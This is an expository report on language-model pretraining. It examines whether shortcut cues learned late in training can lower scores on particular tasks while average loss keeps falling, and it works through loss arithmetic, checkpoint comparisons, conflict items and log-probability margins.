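# Whether shortcuts that take over late in pretraining can hurt task performance while training loss keeps falling

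## Training loss, downstream tasks and the claim at issue

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of building a model, developers run it on an enormous body of text, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Knowing grammar, arithmetic and geography helps with prediction, so the model learns a good deal of each without being taught them explicitly. Researchers use tests to measure how much it has learned.

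Scores on those tests, or downstream tasks, mostly rise as prediction improves, which is one reason developers watch the average prediction error closely. But some researchers think they have found cases where a model gets better at predicting text overall and worse at a particular task, because it has come to rely on a simple cue that works for most text but misleads it on that task. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a small model that at first continued "Sue cried because" with *she* but later in the same run preferred *he*. The change did not show in its loss curve.

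### Training loss and checkpoints

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example of next-token prediction in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of only four words, logits of 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that* become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

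The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text goes on with *all*, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with *that*, the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero there, and there is no upper limit on how badly it can do. Training loss is the average of these numbers over all the tokens:

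L = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

where T is the number of predictions. It helps to run the sum backwards as well. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured the loss of a model with 160 million weights on a fixed sample of text and found that it fell from 3.73 at training step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Undoing the logarithm, the typical probability of the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) went from about 2.4 per cent to about 6.9 per cent. That is a large improvement, and one spread over every kind of token in the sample.

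A loss curve plots this average against the number of training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. The curve jitters because some batches are harder than others, so a fixed sample is better for comparing two particular moments. Overfitting, in which a model merely memorises its training text, is less of a worry than in most machine learning because large models are often trained on most of their text only once. For example, the smaller of the two models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) made a single pass through 5.93 trillion tokens. A falling curve in such a run mostly reflects better prediction of text that is new to the model.

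During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, partly so they can recover from crashes. A researcher can give an early checkpoint and a late one the same test to see what has changed.

### Inside the model

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. Much of what is added comes from attention heads. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings in a weighted sum of their information. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where attention at *it* gives large weights to *chicken* and *road*, the two things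 the pronoun might refer to. Each layer has several heads with their own weights, so different heads can pick up different relationships. The 160-million-weight model above has 144 heads in total. After the last layer, a final calculation converts the vector at the current position into logits.

Attention heads matter for the rest of this report because a researcher can replace the output of one head, leave everything else alone, and measure the effect on the logits.

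A model can also reach an answer through in-context learning or in-weights learning. In-context learning means working out the task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the two conflict with prompts that label every favourable film review "Negative". A model that follows the examples will label the next favourable review "Negative", while one that relies on its training will label it "Positive".

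### How to score a model that only predicts text

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, may respond to a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Evaluators get around this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers. To test whether a model can recognise sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin give it the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and check whether *positive* or *negative* is the more probable next token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the more common method for pretraining, whereas for models with further training, evaluators usually check the written answer against a key.

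When an answer has several tokens, the evaluator adds up their log-probabilities. Every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so the evaluator may choose to divide the sum by the number of characters. The evaluator also chooses whether to show the model only the question and have it predict the text of the answer (the cloze format), or to show it all the options with letters attached and have it predict a letter. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable-looking combinations of such choices, and the second ranked the models largely in the reverse order of the first. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the developers of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running these tests, lists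 sensitivity to the setup as one of the field's standing problems. A drop in score between two checkpoints therefore means little unless the setup was identical at both, and it is more convincing if it also appears under a different setup.

The choice of metric matters even more here. Accuracy measures how often the model gives the right answer a higher score than the alternatives, while other metrics depend only on the right answer's probability. Ettinger and colleagues guide their small-scale experiments with one of these, bits per byte, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the right answer has a probability of 0.10 and a tempting wrong one 0.05, and that at a later checkpoint they have 0.15 and 0.30. The later checkpoint does better on bits per byte but worse on accuracy, because it now ranks the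 wrong answer first.

The most informative number here is the log-probability margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer the shortcut leads to. In the invented case, it falls from +0.69 to −0.69 nats. For single-token answers, the margin equals the difference between the two answers' logits, because the softmax total is the same for both and cancels. The logit differences that Dahiya and Blondin report can therefore be read in the same way as the log-probability margins that Li and Sreedhar report.

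Following established practice, Qian and colleagues treat monotonicity, a score that rises steadily with training, as one sign of a good evaluation setup. This is sensible for a developer comparing training corpora. But selecting setups or tasks for smoothly rising curves tends to exclude those on which models really do get worse, which probably makes this sort of decline harder to notice.

### The open models

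Almost all the evidence comes from three families of models whose developers have released intermediate checkpoints.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), with 154 checkpoints each. They trained all of them on the same public text in the same order for about 300 billion tokens. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI produced the OLMo series, which runs from *OLMo* (2024), released with more than 500 checkpoints, to the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models of Olmo 3. In *Apertus*, a Swiss project, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They used a variant of the usual loss that discourages word-for-word recall.

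Many other developers publish only the finished weights. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) argue in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that these are not enough for many kinds of research. They cannot answer the question here, because a finished model does not show what it could do halfway through training. Even a few checkpoints may not be enough. Before Pythia, the best suite in Biderman and colleagues' comparison included models with as few as thirty checkpoints, and a dip that lasts for one per cent of training can fall between two of those. Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps to study one such dip more closely than Pythia's 1,000-step interval allows.

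Researchers also need the training text, because without it they can guess that a cue was useful for prediction but cannot count how often it was. Pythia and OLMo both come with tools for recovering exactly which text the model was trained on at each step. The text also shows when the developers changed the data mix. Olmo 3's training ends with specially selected material, heavy in mathematics and code, so a score that changes when that material is introduced may only reflect the new data. Wen and colleagues leave out those later stages for this reason.

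Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data can also turn out differently by chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 more Pythia models, nine for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, so that researchers could check whether an oddity in one run also appears in other runs of the same size.

The laboratories with the strongest commercial models do not publish their checkpoints or training text, so outsiders cannot make these comparisons for those models. Anything outsiders say about them is an extrapolation.

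### The claim in four conditions

Take two checkpoints from the same pretraining run. The claim is that, for some task:

1. training loss is lower at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one;
2. the score on the task is also lower;
3. the model relies more on a shortcut, meaning roughly a cue that helps with ordinary text but gives wrong answers where it conflicts with the rule the task requires;
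4. that greater reliance causes the lower score.

The first two are easy to observe. Anyone can download a pair of small checkpoints, run both over the same text and test items, and compare the results. This requires no theory, only some care to check that a drop is larger than the noise. On standard tests, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell between roughly steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all their model sizes except the largest. A falling score has many possible causes, however, and they connect this one with a known limitation of small models, a mismatch between the size of the internal vectors and what the output layer needs, rather than with a shortcut.

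The dispute is mostly over the last two conditions, and over how often all four hold together. Researchers have to infer reliance on a shortcut from the pattern of errors, because training logs don't show it. They typically compare conflict items, where the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, with matched agreement items, where both give the same answer. If the model fails only on the conflict items, and its wrong answers are the ones the shortcut would give, a shortcut is a good explanation.

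The shortcut still may not be the cause of the worse task performance. A model might lose the correct rule for some unrelated reason and fall back on a cue whose strength has not changed, and its wrong answers would look the same. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment that changes the model or its training data. Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of attention heads that seemed to push a 160-million-parameter Pythia model towards a wrong name. They replaced the output of those heads with an average taken from other prompts, and the logit difference moved by 0.80 in favour of the right name. Li and Sreedhar changed how often the training text supported the rule and trained again. Both kinds of experiment take far more work than running a benchmark, and they cover only a few tasks so far.

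A single well-documented case shows that a score can fall while loss improves, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. With 154 checkpoints and a few hundred tasks to search through, it would be surprising if nobody could find an example. Showing that the drop happened late in pretraining also takes separate evidence, because the four conditions can hold for any two checkpoints, including two from the first hours of a run. In the Pythia model that Dahiya and Blondin analyzed, accuracy reached its lowest point at step 2,000 of 143,000.

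## How average loss can fall while one task gets worse

Training loss is an average, so it can fall while some of the losses that go into it rise. To see how large a failure it can hide, sort the tokens of a fixed sample of text into kinds, such as pronouns, closing brackets and the digits of sums. The average is then a weighted sum:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here w₁ is the share of tokens that belong to the first kind, L₁ is the model's average loss on them, and likewise for the other kinds. The shares stay the same from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the change in the average loss is the same sum with each L replaced by its change.

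Suppose that one token in 10,000 tests a particular rule, and that the model's loss on those tokens rises from 0.1 to 3.0 nats. The probability it gives to the right token has dropped from about 90 per cent to 5 per cent, so it has more or less lost the rule. Meanwhile its loss on every other token falls by 0.01 nats, which means that the right token becomes about 1 per cent more probable than before. The change in training loss is

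ΔL = 0.0001 × 2.9 − 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ −0.0097

If the model had kept the rule, the average would have fallen by 0.0100. The higher loss on tokens that test the rule would cancel the improvement elsewhere only if those tokens made up about one in 290.

Ordinary pretraining does not prevent one task from getting worse while average loss falls. A weight update that improves predictions of many common tokens and worsens predictions of a few rare ones can still lower the average loss.

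### Zero-sum learning

Rising losses on individual tokens are common in real training runs. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked about 320,000 held-out tokens during training. Loss rose on 12 per cent of them, fell notably on only 26 per cent, and stayed low throughout on another 51 per cent. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed a million tokens through five separate runs. Individual tokens often showed sudden rises in loss that were surprisingly consistent from run to run, which suggests that the rises come from the text and the way models learn it, and are not just noise. The models were also less likely to "forget" frequent tokens, as one would expect if training mostly protects the tokens that contribute most to the average loss.

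Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for about 262,000 steps each. The loss fell quickly at first, then its decline slowed abruptly at around step 5,000. This could happen because the changes in individual tokens' losses were getting smaller, or because they were increasingly cancelling each other out.

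To separate the two, they compared each checkpoint with the one at twice as many steps, and recorded the change in loss, Δℓ, on every token of a held-out sample. They then computed the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, and a measure of how far they cancel, which they call destructive interference:

M = Σ|Δℓ| / number of tokens

D = 1 − |ΣΔℓ| / Σ|Δℓ|

If the loss on one token falls by 0.3 and the loss on another rises by 0.1, the net change is 0.2 out of a total movement of 0.4, so D, the fraction of the movement that cancels, is 0.5. D is 0 when every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 when the rises and falls cancel completely. The size of the change in average loss is exactly M × (1 − D), where M is the average absolute change per token, so any slowdown must come from a smaller M or a larger D.

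Over the slowdown, M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make it ten times slower. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from cancellation. Mircea and colleagues call this state zero-sum learning, because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

It is worth working out what a D of 0.95 means. The net improvement is only 5 per cent of all the movement, so improvements must make up 52.5 per cent of it and worsening 47.5 per cent. (These are shares of the total change in loss and not of the number of tokens.) Multiplying by M gives the amounts per token:

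| Nats per token | Before the slowdown | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change (M) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Total improvement | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Total worsening | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Net fall in loss | 0.375 | 0.025 |

The worsening grew only modestly. The larger change is that the improvements more than halved, so that they barely exceed it.

The proposed cause is a conflict between gradients. A token's gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise its loss fastest, and for a small update the change in its loss is roughly the dot product of that gradient with the update. If two tokens have opposed gradients, an update that lowers the loss on one tends to raise it on the other. Mircea and colleagues found that this opposition peaked around the time of the slowdown, and that the dot-product approximation closely matched the real changes from then on. They also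 considered whether the updates overshot for some tokens. Overshooting would fit a loss surface that was becoming more sharply curved, but they found it was becoming flatter. Interference was milder in larger models, perhaps because having more weights allows more changes that suit many tokens at once. The basic pattern also held when the batch size and optimizer changed, and it appeared in models trained with a separate codebase on different text.

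Two details limit how much of this applies to late shortcuts. The slowdown comes about 2 per cent of the way through these runs and D stays high afterwards, so zero-sum learning is normal for most of pretraining and can't explain why a model would get worse at a particular task at a particular time. D also falls as the interval between the two checkpoints grows, so some tokens that got worse between one checkpoint and the next must recover later, and part of that 47.5 per cent is temporary.

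In principle, a failure is slightly harder to miss late in training, because there is less improvement to offset it. The curve fitted to the 472-million-parameter model implies that its loss fell by only about 0.0004 nats over the last 1,000 steps. Losing the rule in the example above adds 0.0003 nats, so if that happened within those steps, it would cancel most of the gain. But nobody would see this on a loss curve, because loss normally varies much more than that between batches.

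### From worse tokens to a worse task

Loss can rise on some tokens without the model getting worse at anything. Suppose the training text contains many reports of fair coin tosses. An early checkpoint gives *heads* a probability of 0.9, and a later one gives *heads* and *tails* 0.5 each. The loss has risen from 0.11 to 0.69 when the result is *heads* and fallen from 2.30 to 0.69 when it is *tails*. Loss is higher on half of these tokens and D is about 0.54, but the model has only stopped being overconfident. Some of the worsening that Mircea and colleagues measured is probably harmless in this way, though their measure can't show how much.

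A test score may also stay the same when the model gets worse at predicting a token. If the probability of the right answer drops from 0.90 to 0.55, the loss on that token rises by about half a nat, but the answer still ranks first, so the model still gets the item right.

A task score falls only if the worsening is large enough to change which answer ranks first and affects many of the task's items together. Scattered damage rarely does that, but a shortcut could, because a single cue can push the model towards the wrong answer on every item where the cue and the rule conflict. Zero-sum learning is therefore compatible with harmful shortcuts, but it isn't evidence that models learn them. In the one comparison with task scores in Mircea and colleagues' work, checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from after its slowdown typically did better on downstream tasks than checkpoints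 of the 7-billion-parameter model that had the same loss but came from before or during its own slowdown. This suggests instead that what a model learns in the zero-sum phase generally helps with tasks, although the comparison mixes the effect of model size with that of longer training.

How well the average loss reflects a given task depends on how many of the averaged tokens are relevant to that task, and often very few are. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, to check, for each token, whether models that predict it better also score higher on a given benchmark. The relationship was close to random for most tokens and strong for only a small fraction.

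Tasks that require a model to use information from far back in a long text are the clearest example. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), training loss did not correlate well with performance on these tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes several studies with similar results. It also describes a remedy called LongPPL, which restores a strong correlation by averaging only over tokens whose prediction depends on the distant context. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) extends the idea to other skills by weighting each token by its importance for the task. These studies compare different models rather than successive checkpoints of one model, but in both cases an average over all tokens is a poor measure of a skill that matters for only a few of them.

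### The evidence that lower loss goes with better scores

Developers nevertheless rely on loss as a guide to task performance, and they have good reason to. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, some of them all code and others with none. They then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to questions from standard benchmarks, and found that a simple curve related it to the model's training loss:

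task loss ≈ K × (training loss − E)^κ + E′

E and E′ are the lowest values that the two losses could reach with unlimited data and model size, and K and κ are positive numbers fitted for each pair of dataset and task. On a curve of this form, task loss always falls as training loss falls. The fits were noisier for some tasks than for others, but they extrapolated reasonably well to models trained with twenty times as much computation.

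Two studies from 2026 extend the evidence to models that train on the same text many times. Such models can lower their training loss by memorising, so researchers use validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some on repeated text and some on paraphrases of it. When they plotted average benchmark performance against validation loss, all the runs fell on a single curve, regardless of how each model had reached its loss.

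In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the training text instead, for instance by replacing some tokens at random or reversing the order. They compared seven models trained this way with an ordinary one. All seven had lower validation loss and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the strongest version of this view in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the claim that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, regardless of size or even architecture. They take this principle from earlier experiments and assume it in their own work.

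This evidence makes it unlikely that late shortcuts do broad damage. If they regularly harmed many ordinary tasks at once, average scores would stop improving as loss fell, but in these studies they keep improving. Any harm must be limited to a few tasks, or to kinds of questions that standard benchmarks rarely include.

### Single tasks within one run

A higher average score is weak evidence about any single task, because an average over tasks can hide a failure just as an average over tokens can. If seven benchmarks each gain one point and an eighth loses five, the mean still rises by a quarter of a point. In Chen and colleagues' study, all seven altered models beat the ordinary one on average, but six of them did worse on PIQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday physical situations. The model with the lowest loss scored 53.2 per cent on PIQA, compared with 56.0 for the ordinary model.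 Each question has two options, so these scores are close to guessing, and Chen and colleagues consider individual scores too noisy to rank the methods. That is a fair reason not to call the drop a real decline, but it also means that the study could not have detected one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. Some of the other 28 got worse, or rose and then fell, but the group also includes tasks with noisy scores, no trend, or a sudden jump upwards. Results also depended on the setup. Performance on one commonsense benchmark rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another that used a different number of answer choices. The count is a good reason not to assume that any given task will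 improve predictably as loss falls, though it is a poor estimate of how often tasks get worse.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, which can rise even while a wrong answer overtakes it. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, reports a case where probability-based metrics and accuracy favoured different models. One was trained with DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately and merge at intervals. In the longest comparison, its validation loss was 3.128, against 3.091 for the best ordinary run with the same number of steps. It also had slightly worse bits per byte on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. But its HellaSwag accuracy was 45.8 per cent, against 40.7 for the ordinary run. Given that result, there is no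 general reason why a model's accuracy on a task could not be lower even though its loss is better.

Most of these comparisons are also between separate runs, whereas the claim about shortcuts concerns two checkpoints of the same run. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used only the final checkpoint of each model, so their data would not show that a model had learned a task, lost it and learned it again. They would miss a case like the Pythia model that preferred repeated names, whose loss kept falling while it failed. Comparisons within a run have the opposite problem, because scores on single tasks fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Min found this fluctuation to be considerable in small models.

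Some older evidence from within single runs mostly favours longer training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) kept training models on simplified, artificially generated text after their loss had levelled off, and performance on downstream tasks kept improving. The result may not carry over, because their models learned to fill in masked words rather than predict the next token, and the tasks involved further training. But it does show that models with the same loss can differ in what they can do, as does Mircea and colleagues' comparison of the two OLMo models. Perplexity is therefore at best an approximate guide to capability.

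Even an exact correspondence between loss and task performance would not rule out a decline, because performance could depend only on loss without always rising as loss falls. Performance on a task could improve until the loss reached 3.0, get worse between 3.0 and 2.7, and then recover, and the correspondence would still hold if every model trained on that data did the same. Models of different sizes should then get worse at the task at about the same loss, though at different training steps. The Pythia models would be well suited to testing this because they all saw the same text in the same order.

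## What counts as a shortcut in next-token prediction

Testing whether shortcuts cause these declines requires a definition of a shortcut that doesn't depend on the score falling. The term comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into fixed categories. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing once position stopped matching shape, because it had been sorting by position.

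Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically. The intended solution works on both. In their example, shape and position each sort the training pictures perfectly, so the pictures alone don't make shape the right basis. People make that judgement, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

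### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that can lead a network to depend on a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. They created artificial data with two cues and varied each property separately. For example, they made a cue more available by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing it into the input. When one cue was right 90 per cent of the time and the other was right only 85 per cent of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied too much on the less reliable cue.

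The two cues were correlated, so even an optimal classifier would rely to some extent on the less reliable one. To measure whether the network relied on it "too much", Hermann and colleagues subtracted the optimal classifier's reliance from the network's and counted only the excess as shortcut bias. Predictivity and availability are not fully independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability in an image classifier rose with its correlation with the true label.

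A general preference for *he* over *she* is about as available as a cue can be, because it requires no information from the prompt. To use the name *Sue* as a cue, a model has to associate it with a gender and carry that information to the pronoun's position.

### When the label is the next word

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading cues in training data but limited this to classification tasks. They say it is difficult to separate meaningful cues from spurious ones in next-token prediction because the set of labels is the whole vocabulary. The name *Spielberg* in a film review should not affect a classifier's judgement of whether the review is favourable, but it should affect a language model's predictions because it makes *Jaws* more likely to appear in the next sentence.

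Calling the cue a shortcut is also awkward because it does predict the text. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer, beyond what the core feature provides, during training but not when the model is in use. The frequency of *he* does not fit this definition well, because *he* is presumably just as common in the ordinary text that the model processes later. The cue stops being useful only on the test items.

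Researchers disagree about how many correlations to call spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view, that all simple correlations between single features and labels are spurious in language understanding, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. They agree that the word *amazing* is useful for sorting film reviews, but think it should not help a machine pass a test of understanding. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object that default assumptions are part of understanding. If someone asks who the president of the United States is without mentioning a year, the sensible answer is the current president, which a model without such defaults could not give.

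I think the most useful answer for this purpose is that it depends on the task.

 

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that words correlate with labels in almost any realistic text, even when changing the word would not change the label, and concluded that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious cues relative to the task. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to sort birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to sort them by habitat. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers rarely use "spurious" in its statistical sense, a correlation without causation, and usually mean that the correlation is irrelevant to the task,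 fails on new data, differs from what a person would use, or does harm.

For a language model, a shortcut is a cue that lowers loss on the training text but gives wrong answers where it disagrees with the intended rule, the one that gives right answers throughout the task. A model that uses a shortcut may still be predicting the text well, and whether it is affects what further training should do. If the shortcut's answer is the more likely continuation in the training text, even in the contexts that the task tests, better prediction means a worse score, and more training should not help. If the intended rule's answer is more likely there, the model is overusing the cue, which raises its loss in those contexts. Further training should then tend to correct the overuse, unless gains on other tokens outweigh the added loss.

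### Four hard cases

*He* can correctly follow "Sue cried because", as in "Sue cried because he had left." Li and Sreedhar counted word pairs in their web text and found 4,547 cases that supported the rule and 9,908 that supported the competing preference, so *he* is a good bet for a predictor that ignores the name. The counts probably don't show that *he* is the better bet after *Sue*, because a word pair is too short to include a name from earlier in the sentence. Schwartz and Stanovsky's defence of default assumptions doesn't show this either, because it justifies guessing *he* only when the context gives no clue, and here the name is a clue. The preference is therefore sound in general but most likely too strong in this sentence, though a count of pronouns after girls' names could overturn that conclusion.

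Copying a name is harder to call spurious. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, a name already in the sentence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes cues that are irrelevant to the answer from cues that are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word *not* when judging whether two sentences contradict each other. Copying is closer to the second kind. A model needs it to narrow the candidates to Mary and John, and goes wrong only if it has no way to rule out John. Still, *John* is an unlikely next word here, because people seldom write that John gave a drink to John.

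When the labels in a prompt are reversed, whether the memorised label is a good prediction depends on how much of the prompt the model has seen. Suppose that one labelled list in a thousand has its labels reversed, and that 5 per cent of the labels in any list are mistakes. Each reversed example then makes the odds that the whole list is reversed 19 times higher (0.95 divided by 0.05). The probability is about 27 per cent after two such examples and 87 per cent after three, so the memorised label is the better prediction only until the model has seen the third. A model that still answers "Positive" after a long run of reversed examples is predicting the text badly as well as failing the task.

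The last case is calling a statement true because it sounds true. Wen and colleagues give the model examples that are obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then test it on surprising ones, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true. The examples fit "sounds true" just as well as "is true". People repeat common misconceptions as fact, so a model that predicts web text well should give them some probability. But a list that labels statements true or false is probably accurate, and people often write about surprising facts because they are surprising. Of the four cases, the shortcut is most likely to match the training text in this one, at least for misconceptions that are more widespread than their corrections.

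### Conflict and agreement items

"Sue cried because" is a conflict item for the preference for *he*, since the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. They give the same answer on the matching agreement item, "Tom cried because". Hermann and colleagues used the same design with photographs of birds. As the background became a more reliable guide in training, accuracy rose on photographs where bird and background matched and fell on those where they did not. Both changes were larger than an optimal classifier would show.

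Comparing two checkpoints has four possible outcomes. If accuracy holds steady on both conflict and agreement items, there is no decline to explain. If it falls on both, the model has probably lost something more general, such as the ability to handle that type of sentence. If it falls only on agreement items, this shortcut is not the cause, and the model may have developed the opposite preference, answering *she* whatever the name. If it falls only on conflict items, the decline suggests a shortcut.

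Even then, good scores on agreement items don't show that the model still has the intended rule, because the shortcut alone is enough to answer them. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave the right label at every checkpoint tested when labels recurred in the prompt. At step 10,000, disabling sixteen attention heads that respond to repeated tokens moved its margin on those prompts from +0.11 to −1.96. When each label appeared only once, so that copying a repeated label could not help, the margin was negative at every checkpoint, which shows that the model had never learned the task and had got its right answers by copying.

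Conflict items can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues tested the model RoBERTa-large on whether one sentence follows from another, where the shortcut is to predict that it does if the two share most of their words. The model scored 56.2 per cent on conflict items from a purpose-built test, but 93.6 per cent on those from the ordinary dataset. The purpose-built items contained constructions that were rare in the model's training examples, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". Pairs that differ only in a name largely avoid this problem.

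### The log-probability margin

Accuracy records only which answer was more probable. The log-probability margin, which is the right answer's log-probability minus that of the shortcut's answer, also shows by how much. The right answer's share of the two answers' combined probability is 1/(1 + e^−margin), so a margin of zero gives 50 per cent.

Suppose the intended rule adds 2.0 nats in favour of *she* after a girl's name, and a general preference, or prior, adds 1.5 nats in favour of *he*. The margin for *she* on "Sue cried because" is +0.5, and *she* gets 62 per cent. If the prior grows to 2.5 nats while the rule stays the same, the margin becomes −0.5 and *she* gets 38 per cent. On a test of identical items, accuracy drops from 100 per cent to 0, even though the rule is as strong as before.

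Margins vary across real items, so accuracy usually falls less abruptly. If the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the same shift lowers accuracy from 69 per cent to 31 per cent.

The same drop could occur because the rule weakened. The margin on agreement items helps to tell the two explanations apart, because there the rule and the prior push in the same direction and their strengths add up:

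| | Rule | Prior | Conflict margin | Agreement margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Later, if the prior grew | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Later, if the rule weakened | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

Accuracy on agreement items is 100 per cent in every row, but the margin rises when the prior grows and falls when the rule weakens. Half the sum of the two margins gives the strength of the rule, and half the difference gives the strength of the prior. This assumes that the rule is equally strong for *Sue* and *Tom* and that its effect adds to the prior's, which is only roughly true of a real model.

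In the same example, if *he* and *she* are the only candidates, the stronger prior raises training loss by 0.5 nats at each conflict position and lowers it by about 0.019 nats at each agreement position. Across these two kinds of position, it lowers total loss only if agreement positions are at least 27 times as common. Sentences with no informative name can change this result, because there the stronger prior lowers loss by about 0.12 nats whenever the next word is *he*. A model that applied the stronger prior only in those sentences would get this reduction without the increase at conflict positions.

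A margin compares only two answers, not the whole vocabulary. At the worst checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin found average probabilities of only 0.024 for the repeated name and 0.012 for the right one, so the model would usually have continued with another word. Wen and colleagues also report the plain difference between the two probabilities, which always has the same sign as the margin but can look negligible when both answers are unlikely. Here the difference would be −0.012, whereas the logarithm of the ratio is about −0.70.

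### Evidence from inside the model

In a test with two possible answers, every wrong answer matches the shortcut's answer, even if something else caused the error. Dahiya and Blondin therefore added a third name that did not appear in the prompt, and measured the right name's logit minus the larger of the other two names' logits. When they replaced the output of the heads that seemed to favour the repeated name, this stricter margin improved in all four models, but the improvement was clearly distinguishable from zero in only two.

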